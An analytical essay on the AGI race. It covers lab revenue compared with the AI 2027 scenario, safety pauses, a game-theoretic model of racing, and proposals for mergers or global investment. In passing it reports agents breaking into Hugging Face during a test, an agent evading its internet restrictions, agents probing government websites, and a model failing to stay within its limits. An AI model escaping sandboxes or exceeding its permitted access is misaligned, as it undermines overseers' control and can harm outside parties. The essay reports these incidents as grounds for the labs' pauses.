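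Low expected AI companies to have trouble earning enough to progress at the scenario's speed. *AI 2027* relied on a forecast by the research company FutureSearch that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027. FutureSearch pointed to companies such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, whose annual revenue grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years. But another TikTok user costs ByteDance almost nothing, while every answer from ChatGPT uses computing power. FutureSearch also assumed that OpenAI could charge $2,000 a month for an AI office worker, $10,000 for a software engineer and $20,000 for a researcher. Low thought competition would push these prices down, since other laboratories in the scenario were less than a year behind OpenBrain, which often kept its best models off the market.

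Low also thought most businesses couldn't use a raw model profitably. They would need other companies to adapt it to their work, which would take time. With little revenue, AI companies would have smaller research budgets and run fewer experiments, so AI would improve more slowly. A laboratory that needed money would also have to use more of its chips to serve customers. He accepted that these limits would weaken after superintelligence, but expected them to matter until then.

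A commenter replied that ChatGPT had needed only a startup with good researchers and enough money, not an ecosystem. But the models behind it also depended on one very large partner, Microsoft, which built the computer OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### Revenue as a test

So far, revenue hasn't held the laboratories back, though Low expected it to. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in *AI 2027*. The scenario has its leading company reach $55 billion by the end of 2026. At a constant growth rate, that company would have reached about $36 billion by mid-August.

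The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios put its recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. A 75% rise in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may have counted different things. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The two companies may also count revenue differently. But even the lowest of these figures is above the scenario's revenue figure.

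This is strong evidence against the prediction of slow revenue, but not against everything Low said about speed. The revenue totals don't show profit, or whether anyone pays $10,000 a month for an AI engineer. His point about customers using up chips still holds, because OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve them. A company doesn't fall behind its rivals if they do the same, but all of them do less research than they could.

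The revenue figures are also evidence against a single winner. In the scenario, one company earns far more than its rivals and can spend the money on staying ahead. In 2026, two companies had roughly similar revenue, and Google could pay for its laboratory from its other businesses, so revenue supported a closer race than the scenario describes.

Revenue is a weaker guide to how near AGI is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used it to help estimate when an automated coder would arrive, but gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up research. They thought it was clearer how much an automated coder would speed up research than how much revenue it would bring in.

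The claim about control has held up better. OpenAI was still looking for investors in September, when Bloomberg reported that it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, well below the scenario's $2.5 trillion. OpenAI also rents nearly all its chips. But investors and suppliers don't necessarily want a laboratory to slow down. Low's own example is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, which failed partly because Microsoft, an outside partner, supported him.

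Even if Low is right about control, that doesn't affect where AGI is first built. If OpenAI's researchers train an AGI on rented chips with SoftBank's money, they have still built it inside OpenAI. The investors and suppliers affect what OpenAI can do with the AGI afterwards.

### When the leader stops

In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, which seems to be working against the company. The managers hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenAI paused more than once in 2026, even though its rivals were much closer than that.

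In July, OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August. Anthropic also had incidents and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

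OpenAI paused again in September, halting the training and testing of its most capable models and no longer running them with access to tools. The last measure matters most for a race, because it also stops the company from using those models as researchers. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

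If rivals keep working, a pause shortens the leader's lead by about the length of the pause. OpenBrain could stop for two weeks and still be months ahead, but a company with a lead of a month or less would lose at least half of it. If AI had sped up everyone's research, the company would lose the same amount of time, but rivals would make more progress in that time.

The events of 2026 are poor evidence of how far a pause sets a company back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after lifting its August restrictions, and the model immediately ranked first on ARC-AGI-3. By November, Anthropic was three points ahead of OpenAI on the Intelligence Index. But Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released only two days after the incident on 20 September, already scored slightly higher than Astra, and the pause can't have helped with that. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on the index by November, so it hadn't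 stopped releasing models for long.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three equal laboratories. It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute, x per cent, to use for making its models more capable. With Gan's numbers, the time it takes in months, T, satisfies:

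2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

A laboratory that uses 50% of its compute finishes in 18 months. Using 25% delays it by only about four months, partly because its stock of chips doubles every six months, so it does more of the work after the stock has grown.

For the same reason, a short pause delays a laboratory by less than the length of the pause. By this equation, a laboratory that stops for two months at the beginning finishes about three weeks late. If it stops for two months after 15 months, when progress is much faster, it finishes about seven weeks late. With rivals less than two months behind, either delay could change who is first.

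A laboratory loses much more if it alone holds back for the long term. In Gan's model, the share that would be best for all three laboratories together is 0.06%, which lengthens the period to 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts that share, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and finish in about 20 months, four years before it does. The chance of a catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three adopt it.

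These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the market's reward for speed so that the model's companies would race at 50%. The model also assumes the companies are identical, so it can't show what happens when the most careful one starts with a lead. The finding that rivals slow down only partly when one company stops seems likely to hold with better data.

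### Calls for a common pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, the industry coordinate its speed, and governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The AI Futures Project had published tentative proposals for regulating the pace of US companies a month earlier.

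On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits might make AI safer, but in Gan's model, companies that spend more of their compute on safety also race harder, which cancels part of the benefit.

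A binding limit on research compute would make a tie more likely. In Gan's model, identical companies under the same limit all finish on the same day. They would also tie if each published its discoveries immediately, because no company could get ahead. Real companies differ in their chips and methods, so one would still finish first, but probably by a smaller margin. A limit that applied only to US companies would also give Chinese laboratories time to catch up, although they would start with fewer chips.

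### One Western project

Governments could also end the race between US companies by merging them. In 2017, Greg Brockman considered government ownership a possible last stage for OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, officials draw up a milder plan to seize the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a full merger. A merged project would gain speed mainly by combining the laboratories' chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading US laboratories were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. If, as Gan assumes, four times the research compute doubles the pace, a merged project would be about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI.

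The project could easily lose that advantage. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation, since fewer teams would try different approaches. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the models, or blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips. A blockade would do the most damage if hardware is the bottleneck, which is also when combining chips is most useful. One project would have fewer computer systems to protect, but it would be a much more attractive target.

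Forethought finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate so much power. Each of several competing companies would have a reason to sell its best models and expose its rivals' misconduct. A single project could promise to do without concentrated power, but it could break that promise more easily than a company could ignore its competitors.

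A merger would settle which Western organisation got to AGI first by leaving only one, but it would have to happen early. Combining five companies' staff, code and data centres might take a year or more, and a laboratory already close to AGI could build it before then. In *AI 2027*, the government waits until October 2027, three months after OpenBrain announces AGI, to set up a joint committee of officials and company managers. The state gets only partial control of the AGI, which OpenBrain has already built.

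### A company the world can invest in

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be allowed to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. Any one foreign country's stake would be limited, perhaps to 20%. A rival power that owned part of the leading company would have less reason to race against it or attack it.

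Bostrom argues that familiar property law may be more reliable than a new institution designed in a hurry. He also thinks share ownership would be fairer than a US national project, which would exclude nearly 96% of the world's people. He admits that poor countries would still have very little influence per person unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

The effect on where AGI is first built depends on how many companies there are. With several, the arrangement would resemble today's, and the same laboratories would probably lead. With only one, the host government would help choose the winner. It could subsidize that company, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and let it buy those competitors. The state would then be deciding who was first, mostly by controlling hardware, even though the winner was a private company. Bostrom doesn't say which version he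 prefers.

His proposal would greatly broaden the outside influence that Low described. Investors from dozens of countries could vote on what an AGI company did, and some of its data centres might be abroad to make it harder for the host government to seize the company. The first AGI could then run in several countries even though a single company had built it.

Bostrom also compares his plan with international projects modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up to run communications satellites. These could include more countries from the start, but they would need treaties, staff and chips before they could compete. When he wrote, no government or international body was publicly known to run a frontier AGI project. If AGI is only a few years away, a new government or international project would probably have to take over a leading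 company to have a chance of being first.
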